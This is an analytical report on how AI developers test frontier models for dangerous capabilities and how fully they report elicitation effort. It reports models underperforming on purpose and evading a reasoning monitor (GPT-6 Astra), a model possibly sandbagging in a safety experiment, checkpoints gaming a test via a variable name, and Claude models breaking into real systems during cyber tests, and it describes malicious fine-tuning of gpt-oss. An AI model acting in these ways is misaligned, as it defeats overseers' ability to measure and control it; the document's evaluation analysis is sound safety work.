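In 2023, Anthropic counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the warning threshold at passing half the tasks. It reasoned that a model that succeeded 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to a much higher success rate. It also allowed about $1,000 of inference compute per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Someone was to read the records and summarise why the model had failed, in case poor elicitation was the cause.

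By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was scoring its main software test by the model's average attempt. The test used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each problem would probably take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was an average pass rate above 50%. Over 20 attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 problems, or 23%.

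We can't tell from this average how the model would have scored under the old rule. If it solved the same ten or so problems every time, its score would have been about the same. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 39 of the 42 at least once in ten attempts. The true figure is probably between the two, and the old threshold was 21. Anthropic could have calculated the old-rule score from its 20 attempts and published both numbers.

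Another test in the same system card gives a clearer comparison because it consists of a single task, writing a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. The model reached the required standard in 4 of 30 trials (13%), short of Anthropic's new threshold of 20%. Its estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts, using the pass@k formula given earlier, is about 82%, so it would probably have passed this task under the 2023 rule. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close.

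None of this broke the policy in force at the time. In version 2 of the policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" and treated that ability as an early checkpoint on the way to automating AI research.

The argument for scoring the average is that the threshold concerned replacing an entry-level researcher, who has to be reliable. An engineer who fixes a bug once in ten tries is not much use unless someone can easily tell which try worked. But in software, automatic tests can often show this.

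An outside critic objected that 50% was too high a threshold for single attempts and pointed to Anthropic's own reasoning from 2023. The objection is strong because Anthropic still told testers in version 2 to allow for improvements that others might make after the tests, and it had described the step from a 10% success rate to a much higher one as easy. Anthropic could have kept the average and lowered the threshold to leave room for that improvement. The 20% threshold on the duplicate-removal task left some room, but the 50% threshold on SWE-bench did not.

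The scoring rule mattered for more than one release, because Anthropic kept using the hard SWE-bench problems later in 2025, in its system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Later tests and their admitted limits

Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only models, two release candidates and the final model. Different versions did best in different domains. Anthropic gave the highest score from any version to the executives and board members who oversaw the decision on safeguards, which was cautious. But most of the results in the public system card come from the final model, so readers may have seen lower scores than the decision-makers did.

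Anthropic did not repeat its most realistic test on the final model. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's staff averaged 27% without it and 57% with it. The model roughly doubled scores in both groups, and Anthropic considered increases of up to 2.8-fold acceptable.

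To connect this result to the released model, Anthropic checked that the final version scored within the range of the earlier one on automated tests. This is reasonable evidence that nothing dramatic had changed, but it is limited because Anthropic considered one of the tests, a set of laboratory-biology questions called LAB-Bench, too saturated to rule out a dangerous capability. Two versions can score alike on a saturated test and still differ in how much they help a person over two days.

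The trial also gave participants no help with prompting or using tools, so the result partly measures how well they happened to use the model. A determined attacker would have more than 12 hours to learn how to use it. But Anthropic's staff presumably knew its models well, and their scores rose by about the same factor.

Some gaps remained after Anthropic promised in 2024 to track them. The company used helpful-only models "when available", and it ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools. The missing tools probably did not affect the verdict, since Anthropic no longer relied on that test to rule anything out. The company ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis from the British and American government institutes.

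By February 2026, the difficulty had shifted from missing techniques to the tests themselves. In a note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, though its policy did not yet require one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was a practice run for this kind of assessment, released the previous autumn with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

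Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, rated the risk from automated research as "very low" while noting that the current tests for it were saturating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

When a test is saturated, developers can compare the model with a stronger one instead. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the automated-research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning works if Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the testers tried equally hard with both models. If they tried less hard with Sonnet 5, that may explain part of the difference in scores. Anthropic is better placed to make this comparison than G42, which compares its models with another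 company's, because Anthropic can use the same methods on both models.

Anthropic disclosed a longer list of failures in its August 2026 Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, examined them at length. Most did not break a promise about elicitation, but some bear on how far anyone can trust the tests:

- Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff use it widely, but the evidence for that review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.
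- In a safety experiment, Claude was willing to refine existing ways of making models misbehave but avoided inventing new ones. Staff noticed three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. In a capability test, the same behaviour could pass for a lack of ability.
- During training, the scoring process had accidentally been able to see some of the models' private reasoning, in about 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and testers rely on that reasoning to spot deliberate underperformance. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost every source of this error.

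### Why disclosure can make a company look worse

The August report brought Anthropic some bad publicity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from a failure that the company had disclosed itself. For about eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. The OECD's incident monitor also logged the disclosure in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry that labels the news an incident or hazard. A company that had not disclosed the same mistakes would have attracted neither the headline nor the OECD entry.

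Counts of disclosed lapses are a poor way to compare developers, because they depend on how many lapses a company finds and publishes as well as how many it commits. Suppose one company commits ten lapses, finds eight and publishes six, while another commits twenty, finds five and publishes none. Anyone comparing the published counts would wrongly conclude that the second company follows its policy better. A developer that promises little also has less to disclose, because it has fewer commitments to break.

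Mowshowitz took the August report as modestly good news because he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His view depended on the published failures being a large share of the real total. Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic included, indicated that the company had redacted at least one item in full.

Self-reporting also misses problems the company has not noticed. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had wrongly connected to the internet. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar and based on Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This timing suggests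 that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

Other people inside or close to the company could catch some of what its testers miss. In 2023, Anthropic promised its board a quarterly report on how it was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. In March 2026, it published an updated procedure that gives employees more ways to report possible violations or ask about them informally. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say how many reports staff had made or what came of them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

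Anthropic's policy page has no second list of lapses like the one from October 2024 in its entries up to May 2026. Compliance may have improved, but the promises had also changed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. A year later, in version 2, Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the thresholds that would require level 4 safeguards. It added further thresholds in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Critics accused it of abandoning the original promise. Anthropic replied that the new thresholds were in its policy and that it had tested Opus 4 against them before release.

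## Has OpenAI tested the strongest versions of its models?

OpenAI's promise to test versions of a model trained for a particular kind of misuse was in force from December 2023 to April 2025. Before OpenAI changed its framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, checked its public reports to see whether it had kept that promise (*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, 2025). He found that OpenAI was the only company to have made such a commitment and praised it for that, but he could not tell from the reports whether it was following through.

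He argued that a company that never tests specially trained versions will underestimate its models. It may know that a model gives mediocre advice on designing a new pathogen when it doesn't refuse, but not how good the advice would become after training on that subject. He wanted every leading developer to run such tests, or at least adopt one of several partial improvements.

In the discussion of his post, one reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when a company releases the model. Another agreed, but said that companies sometimes already have a specialised version in-house and don't seem to test that either. Failing to test an existing version is harder to excuse, since the company has already paid to train it and only has to pay for the tests.

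### Did OpenAI do the fine-tuning?

OpenAI has tested some fine-tuned models. When it announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it wrote that it had tested the model with and without safety measures, "using custom fine-tuning and prompts". The announcement did not specify whether this fine-tuning trained the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI had done for its early biology tests, or to be better at a dangerous task, which is what the framework described and what Adler was looking for.

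*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by the research organisation FAR.AI, rated OpenAI's reporting on its reasoning model o1 the most transparent among the leading companies. OpenAI had published results from before and after adding safety measures, so readers could see what the model did when it didn't refuse. Those results are good evidence about refusals, but they don't settle Adler's question, because a model that doesn't refuse can still only show what it has already learned.

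Even people inside the company may have found it hard to tell. One former employee told the AI newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that they never really knew what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it. Adler's cautious wording still fits the public record. OpenAI may have tested versions trained for misuse, but it has not shown that it did so for GPT-4o or o1.

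When OpenAI published the second version of its framework, Adler wrote that he was happy overall to see it updated. But he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because the new version dropped the general promise to fine-tune.

### Which version did OpenAI test?

According to press reports in 2024, OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and left too little time to test the final model. Some people who follow these policies closely thought this was not necessarily a serious failing, because a company with a large safety buffer can rely on careful tests of a recent version. Anthropic's policy worked that way at the time.

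OpenAI's policy had no such buffer. It allowed deployment only if a model scored "Medium" or below once its safeguards were in place, so the decision depended on the scores of the model it was about to release. If the testers rushed that final assessment, there was little else to catch their mistake. (The framework never quite stated that OpenAI would test the final version of every model. The ambiguity hardly matters for GPT-4o, because OpenAI claimed to have evaluated GPT-4o itself.)

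Testing an almost finished model without time pressure may be better than rushing to test the finished one. If the two versions differ only in the last tenth of their initial training, their abilities will be nearly the same, and the unhurried test will be more informative. In practice, though, the earlier version would probably also lack some of the post-training, which can change a model a lot. If the company tests the final model, it also doesn't have to argue that the results carry over.

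OpenAI had to make that argument for o1, released in December 2024. It had run its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, and it judged that the results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in how the model followed instructions and formats. According to the system card, METR had also worked with an earlier checkpoint. Critics complained that the card did not really describe the model customers received. They worried that a company working this way could modestly adjust a model after testing and release it above the "High" threshold without realising.

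OpenAI's reasoning was plausible, since the underlying model had not changed. But small improvements of that kind could raise an agent's score noticeably, even if they added no knowledge of biology or hacking. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism by rerunning its automated tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the framework, said the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", and suggested it was not "very fair" to describe its testing as reduced.

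Shorter testing is not necessarily weaker, because OpenAI had automated much of the process, and automated tests can do overnight what once took a team weeks. Other parts of elicitation, such as building scaffolding and studying failed runs, are harder to speed up. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do enough in a month, which is still far longer than a few days. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI must either have done most of this work on earlier checkpoints or have left some of it out. As with o1, results from earlier checkpoints might not carry over to the final model.

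Adler proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that careful companies would not fall behind their competitors. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of what models will be able to do, instead of more tests just before release, because a powerful model can cause harm while a company is still developing it or using it internally. Starting elicitation early would also ease the time pressure, because developers would have less left to do in the final week.

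More recent accounts suggest longer testing, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underwent weeks of testing before OpenAI classified its hacking ability.

### Releases without a system card

OpenAI has sometimes released a model before its system card, or without one.

- When it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it announced only that the model did not score above "Medium" in any category. Critics pointed out that the framework had promised a published scorecard. The system card came out that August.
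- It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before the safety report. In that report, OpenAI called it a frontier model.
- It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Obsolete noted that OpenAI was advertising the model as significantly better than GPT-4o, its flagship, at coding and following instructions.
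- Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

Whether any of these broke the framework depends on definitions that OpenAI controls. GPT-4.1 came out the day before version 2 of the framework, so it fell under the beta version, which covered "frontier models". If OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not one, the framework did not require it to publish anything. Version 2 also covers frontier models, and in it OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasoning. Version 2 does not define a major deployment, specifically require a system card, or set a deadline, so a report published weeks after a release could satisfy it.

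OpenAI cannot excuse the late safety report for deep research by saying that the model was not a frontier model, because the company itself used the word "frontier". According to Obsolete, OpenAI had also committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety results alongside new frontier models, and on that reading the late report fell short. The delay does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests, but it meant that nobody outside the company could check them for some weeks.

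Some OpenAI customers can buy Pro, a setting in which a model uses extra computing power to work on a question in parallel. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that it tests Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the extra compute could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Yet version 2 of its framework promises tests at the "highest-capability tier of system settings", which appears to be Pro for those customers. OpenAI may have good reasons to expect little difference in most areas. But the earlier worked example showed that repeated attempts and extra compute can carry a model across a threshold, so a company shouldn't assume they won't before it has tested.

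### An open-weight model trained to do harm

OpenAI most clearly did what Adler had asked for in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone could download and retrain them, so version 2 of the framework called for fine-tuning in the tests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used what they called malicious fine-tuning to try to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

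The trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" threshold in both areas. Wallace and colleagues also compared them with other developers' open-weight models, and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to anyone but did not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High". OpenAI also had outside experts review the method, and adopted some but not all of the changes they recommended.

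This is a much stronger rule-out claim than one based on prompting a finished model. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so a model's failure to reach "High" after this training is informative. But the comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below "High". If OpenAI reached that judgment without training o3 for dangerous tasks, nobody knows how close to "High" a maliciously trained o3 would have come. The comparison would still be a strict test of gpt-oss, which received special training that o3 did not, but it would not show how far either model was from the threshold.

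The other doubt is whether OpenAI's conclusion will last. OpenAI cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the conclusion has to hold against whatever training methods and data attackers have years later.

The study also matters for models with private weights because it showed that OpenAI had the staff and methods to train a model for misuse before a launch. When the company leaves out such training for its more capable models, it is choosing which threats to test, and inability is not a convincing explanation.

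### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, described the company's testing in more detail. It placed Astra at "High" for biological and chemical weapons and "Critical" for hacking. That left two levels that OpenAI claimed to rule out, "Critical" in biology and "High" in the ability to speed up AI research.

For the "High" biology tests, OpenAI ran the type of model it released rather than relying on a helpful-only model. It identified the questions that the model refused or answered only in part for safety reasons, and counted them all as correct.

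| Biology test | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the result on the test of hands-on knowledge. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60 before the adjustment and 54 after it. Excluding the 16 questions that account for the difference would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model for OpenAI, excludes refused questions in this way.

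Counting refusals as successes takes little effort and errs on the side of caution, but it corrects only for under-elicitation caused by refusals. It doesn't help when a model answers badly because it lacks a tool or enough time.

OpenAI used a helpful-only version for most of the biology tests connected with the "Critical" threshold, but removing refusals made little difference. On a task that involved predicting which cells a coronavirus can enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. On a task about how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only version did slightly worse, scoring 0.35 against the ordinary version's 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI used the higher score each time. Both versions scored well below the thresholds, which OpenAI called preliminary and had set partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

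In an older test, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one was right each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0.0%, with or without refusals, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it approached the question, perhaps by choosing several candidates or none, and is weak evidence of how much it knows about proteins. OpenAI retired the test for other reasons, including that some checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a software variable.

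OpenAI put the most visible effort into testing hacking ability. In tests on a real browser and a real operating system, it ran Astra in its standard coding scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that lacked some production protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The supervising experts were not allowed to offer ideas. This was a fair test of what Astra could do alone, but a skilled attacker would probably help it.

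The automated hacking tests allowed several attempts. For one reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reported results for both single attempts and the best of four, and counted the tokens used across all four, so readers can judge the effort behind the scores. OpenAI gave no total for the computing used in its capability tests as a whole, though it estimated that part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older type of AI chip.

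OpenAI was less generous with testing in the area of its other rule-out claim. One test of AI research skill asks the model to improve a small language model through further training. The full version allows ten hours per task, but OpenAI used a "Lite" version that allows five. Astra also fixed about 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the warning threshold. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "High" in this category. That model was newer, so the earlier verdict may have been correct, but the margin was evidently too small to justify halving the time on a test.

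OpenAI wrote that it had used scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but it called its results a lower bound because further steps, including fine-tuning, might bring out more capability. Nothing in its account of the capability tests suggests that it trained Astra to be better at dangerous tasks, and version 2 of the framework does not require such training for a model with private weights.

In one respect, though, OpenAI has moved towards what Adler wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, has sections on eight biological risk tests, including most of those OpenAI had used for Astra. This addresses the complaint about specialised versions that companies already have. But OpenAI built Rosalind to help with medicinal chemistry and genomics, so its scores may still be lower than those of a model trained for misuse.

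OpenAI gave outside testers a clearer view of which version they were testing for GPT-6.2 Astra than it had for o1. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received variants with the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards, including one with no safeguards. It could therefore separate what the model could do from what the safeguards blocked.

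The safeguards changed during testing. With the biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests to help disguise dangerous DNA orders from screening software. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. The updated candidates arrived on November 6, eleven days before release. A tester who saw only the first set would have misdescribed the model's refusals, even though its underlying abilities were the same.

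OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also added new kinds of biology test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlighted one in which the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it has to invent methods for computational biology. OpenAI described both as exploratory.

Better tests may not help if a model deliberately underperforms on them. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably tell if Astra tried to hide its abilities.

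Astra did this when instructed to, which is not evidence that it does so unprompted. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that its slightly lower scores on some biology tests might reflect hidden underperformance. Training the model on the tasks themselves is one of the few available checks for hidden underperformance, so OpenAI had a new reason to fine-tune not long after it dropped its general promise to do so.

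## What do published test reports reveal about the effort made?

For most people outside a company, its model report is the main evidence of how hard it tried to bring out what a model can do. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed reports published that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities.

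The three researchers used STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. All three graders helped write it, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good practice. STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a poor test described in full could score higher than an excellent test that the developer didn't describe.

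### How the three reports scored

Three of STREAM's 28 criteria are about elicitation. A developer earns half a point on a criterion by giving every detail on a minimum list, and a full point by adding all or most of the further details.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Further details, for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from those of the released one |
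| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
| Elicitation methods | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and any tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning they used | How they designed the prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, the caps on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are |

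The details must be in the model report itself. A developer that describes its scaffolding only in a separate paper gets no credit, because readers should be able to find all the evidence in one place.

Two of the three graders assessed most of the tests separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one grader made the initial assessment. Before finalising their assessments, the graders sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

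| Report | Test | Applicable criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These totals cover every kind of detail, including how the developers graded answers and whether they compared the model with human experts. Elicitation methods were among seven criteria that no report met even in part.

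Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports include some basic information about elicitation. But a report meets the minimum only if it includes every required item, so a developer that named its tools and scaffolding but not its sampling method would score zero. The result shows that readers could not reconstruct the test conditions, but it doesn't show how much work the testers had done.

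One of the graders' examples shows how a test's format can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a format with one right answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress in this area. SecureBio, which had helped create the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards, so OpenAI was not concealing the improvement.

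In an invented example of good reporting by McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. In another of their examples, the developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. If that threshold applied here, the first two scores would count as such evidence and the third would not. A developer that published only the first score would be accurate, but readers would not know how close the model was to the threshold.

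A developer could get full marks on STREAM's three elicitation criteria without reporting all the staff time it spent on elicitation. STREAM suggests giving the hours testers spent getting around safeguards, but it doesn't require a figure for the rest of the work. The invented example does include such a figure, with six full-time researchers working for eight weeks.

The comparison covers three reports from one season and only one kind of test. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra supports that impression, since it gives the number of attempts and tokens for one hacking test.

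### Few reports disclose the testers' resources

A broader review, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness in older reports. It covered 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The average was 1.15 for how the testers carried out the evaluation, but only 0.35 for their access and resources.

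Just seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, such as computing power or time, and none covered the subject thoroughly. Only some reports described their scaffolding in detail. No report specified when its results would become obsolete, for example after substantial further fine-tuning. This omission is serious when a report rules out a capability, because better elicitation may later overturn that conclusion.

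Staufer and colleagues gave Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 the top score for explaining its evaluation methods but zero for access and resources. Four of Google DeepMind's documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The company could presumably bring its weaker reports closer to the standard of its best one.

Companies rarely break a promise when they omit testers' resources from their reports. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only two required or recommended that reports disclose the testers' access and resources, and neither was among the six company policies, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A developer could therefore follow its own policy without publishing a token budget or the number of weeks its testers worked.

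Staff time may be hard to report precisely. One expert told Staufer and colleagues that it is difficult to measure the resources used in an evaluation when the situation is chaotic. But even a rough figure would help, since readers mostly need to know whether a team spent two days or two months.

Without such details, readers often can't explain why two testers get different results. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a subset of the tasks, while METR had earlier scored it at 0.51 on the same subset. Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the apparent gap between the two models.

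Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The post argues that Anthropic should have explained the difference, even if there was a good reason for it. It also mentions a Meta model whose hacking scores rose when other researchers retested it, and a Google DeepMind score that rose when the company counted several attempts. The post calls these examples cherry-picked, because too little information is public for a systematic analysis. The examples show that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

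### Google DeepMind: from six test results to a long report

Google DeepMind had the weakest result in the STREAM comparison. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, and published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests. It compared these scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

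This doesn't prove Google DeepMind wrong, because an expert-level score on a multiple-choice test is far from showing that a model can help someone make a weapon. The company also mentioned more open-ended tests in which people tried to get harmful help from the model. But it shared no results from those tests, so readers could not see what had outweighed the high scores.

Outsiders also had to wait for the details. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Reed and colleagues date the report they graded to June 27, seven weeks later. Google was already offering the model as a preview during those weeks and describing it as its most advanced for complex tasks. People would therefore have been using the model for weeks before outsiders could find any flaw in the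 elicitation by reading the full report.

Google has since started to publish longer, separate safety reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out that November, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. The later report has a general section on elicitation and two more on eliciting hacking and harmful manipulation. It also covers independent outside testing in each area of misuse, and its biology chapter discusses whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

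The elicitation sections are each about a page long or shorter. That needn't be a weakness, since McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. A page has room for the number of attempts, the token cap and the tools used in each test.

Those figures are particularly important for Google because its promise contains none. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google writes that it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". The wording that METR quoted in December 2025 didn't mention inference compute. The passage on how Google tests models still doesn't mention fine-tuning or removing refusals. Because Google decides what is appropriate, readers can judge whether it kept the promise only by looking at what it did in each test.

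In its framework, Google accepts that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into testing them, and that its tests therefore need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than its own staff at using its models for this purpose. Google may therefore also judge the danger partly by how much the models have sped up its own research. It did this with Argon, and reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research.

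This is a clever way around the elicitation problem, because thousands of skilled employees have good reason to get the most out of the model. It works less well for a new model that staff have not yet learned to use. It also can't replace tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking, where the people with the strongest motives are outside the company.

Readers also need to know which model a set of results covers. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to Argon's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, 2026. Fifteen days later, Google announced another model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) described in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. A low score for Argon is not good evidence that a stronger model is safe, especially in hacking.

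The requirements of Google's framework in such a case depend on how the company classifies the model. A new frontier model needs a full assessment unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version with material gains needs one only if Google believes those gains could undermine its earlier case for safety. Google bases that judgement on information such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may also run some light automated tests. Google called Carbon its "next frontier model", which suggests the stricter rule should apply.

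### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Neither the STREAM comparison nor the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* included anything from xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Reed and colleagues noted that some companies, which they did not name, had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about their biology tests for a useful comparison.

xAI made no promise about elicitation in the framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, so there is little to hold its reports against. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, includes results on how often the model went along with harmful requests. In ordinary chat, the rate was 0%, and it rose to at most 2% when testers used jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model works as an agent, it was 30%.

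Such results measure how reliable a safeguard is. They are useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but they can't support a rule-out claim. The AgentHarm result also makes capability tests more important, because if the model goes along with nearly a third of harmful tasks, the risk depends heavily on how well it can do them.

Some of the missing details need little space. xAI's earlier *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states in one sentence that the company ran all its evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint". For full marks on this criterion, STREAM would also require an estimate of how that checkpoint differed from the released model, but a brief description in words would be enough.

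Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all made promises about elicitation, though each is worded so that only a detailed report could show whether the company kept it:

- Meta's report would need to specify which attacker the company had in mind and how much money, skill and computing power it assumed.
- Microsoft's would need to specify whether testers had trained the model for the task or only given it good prompts and scaffolding, since its framework allows either.
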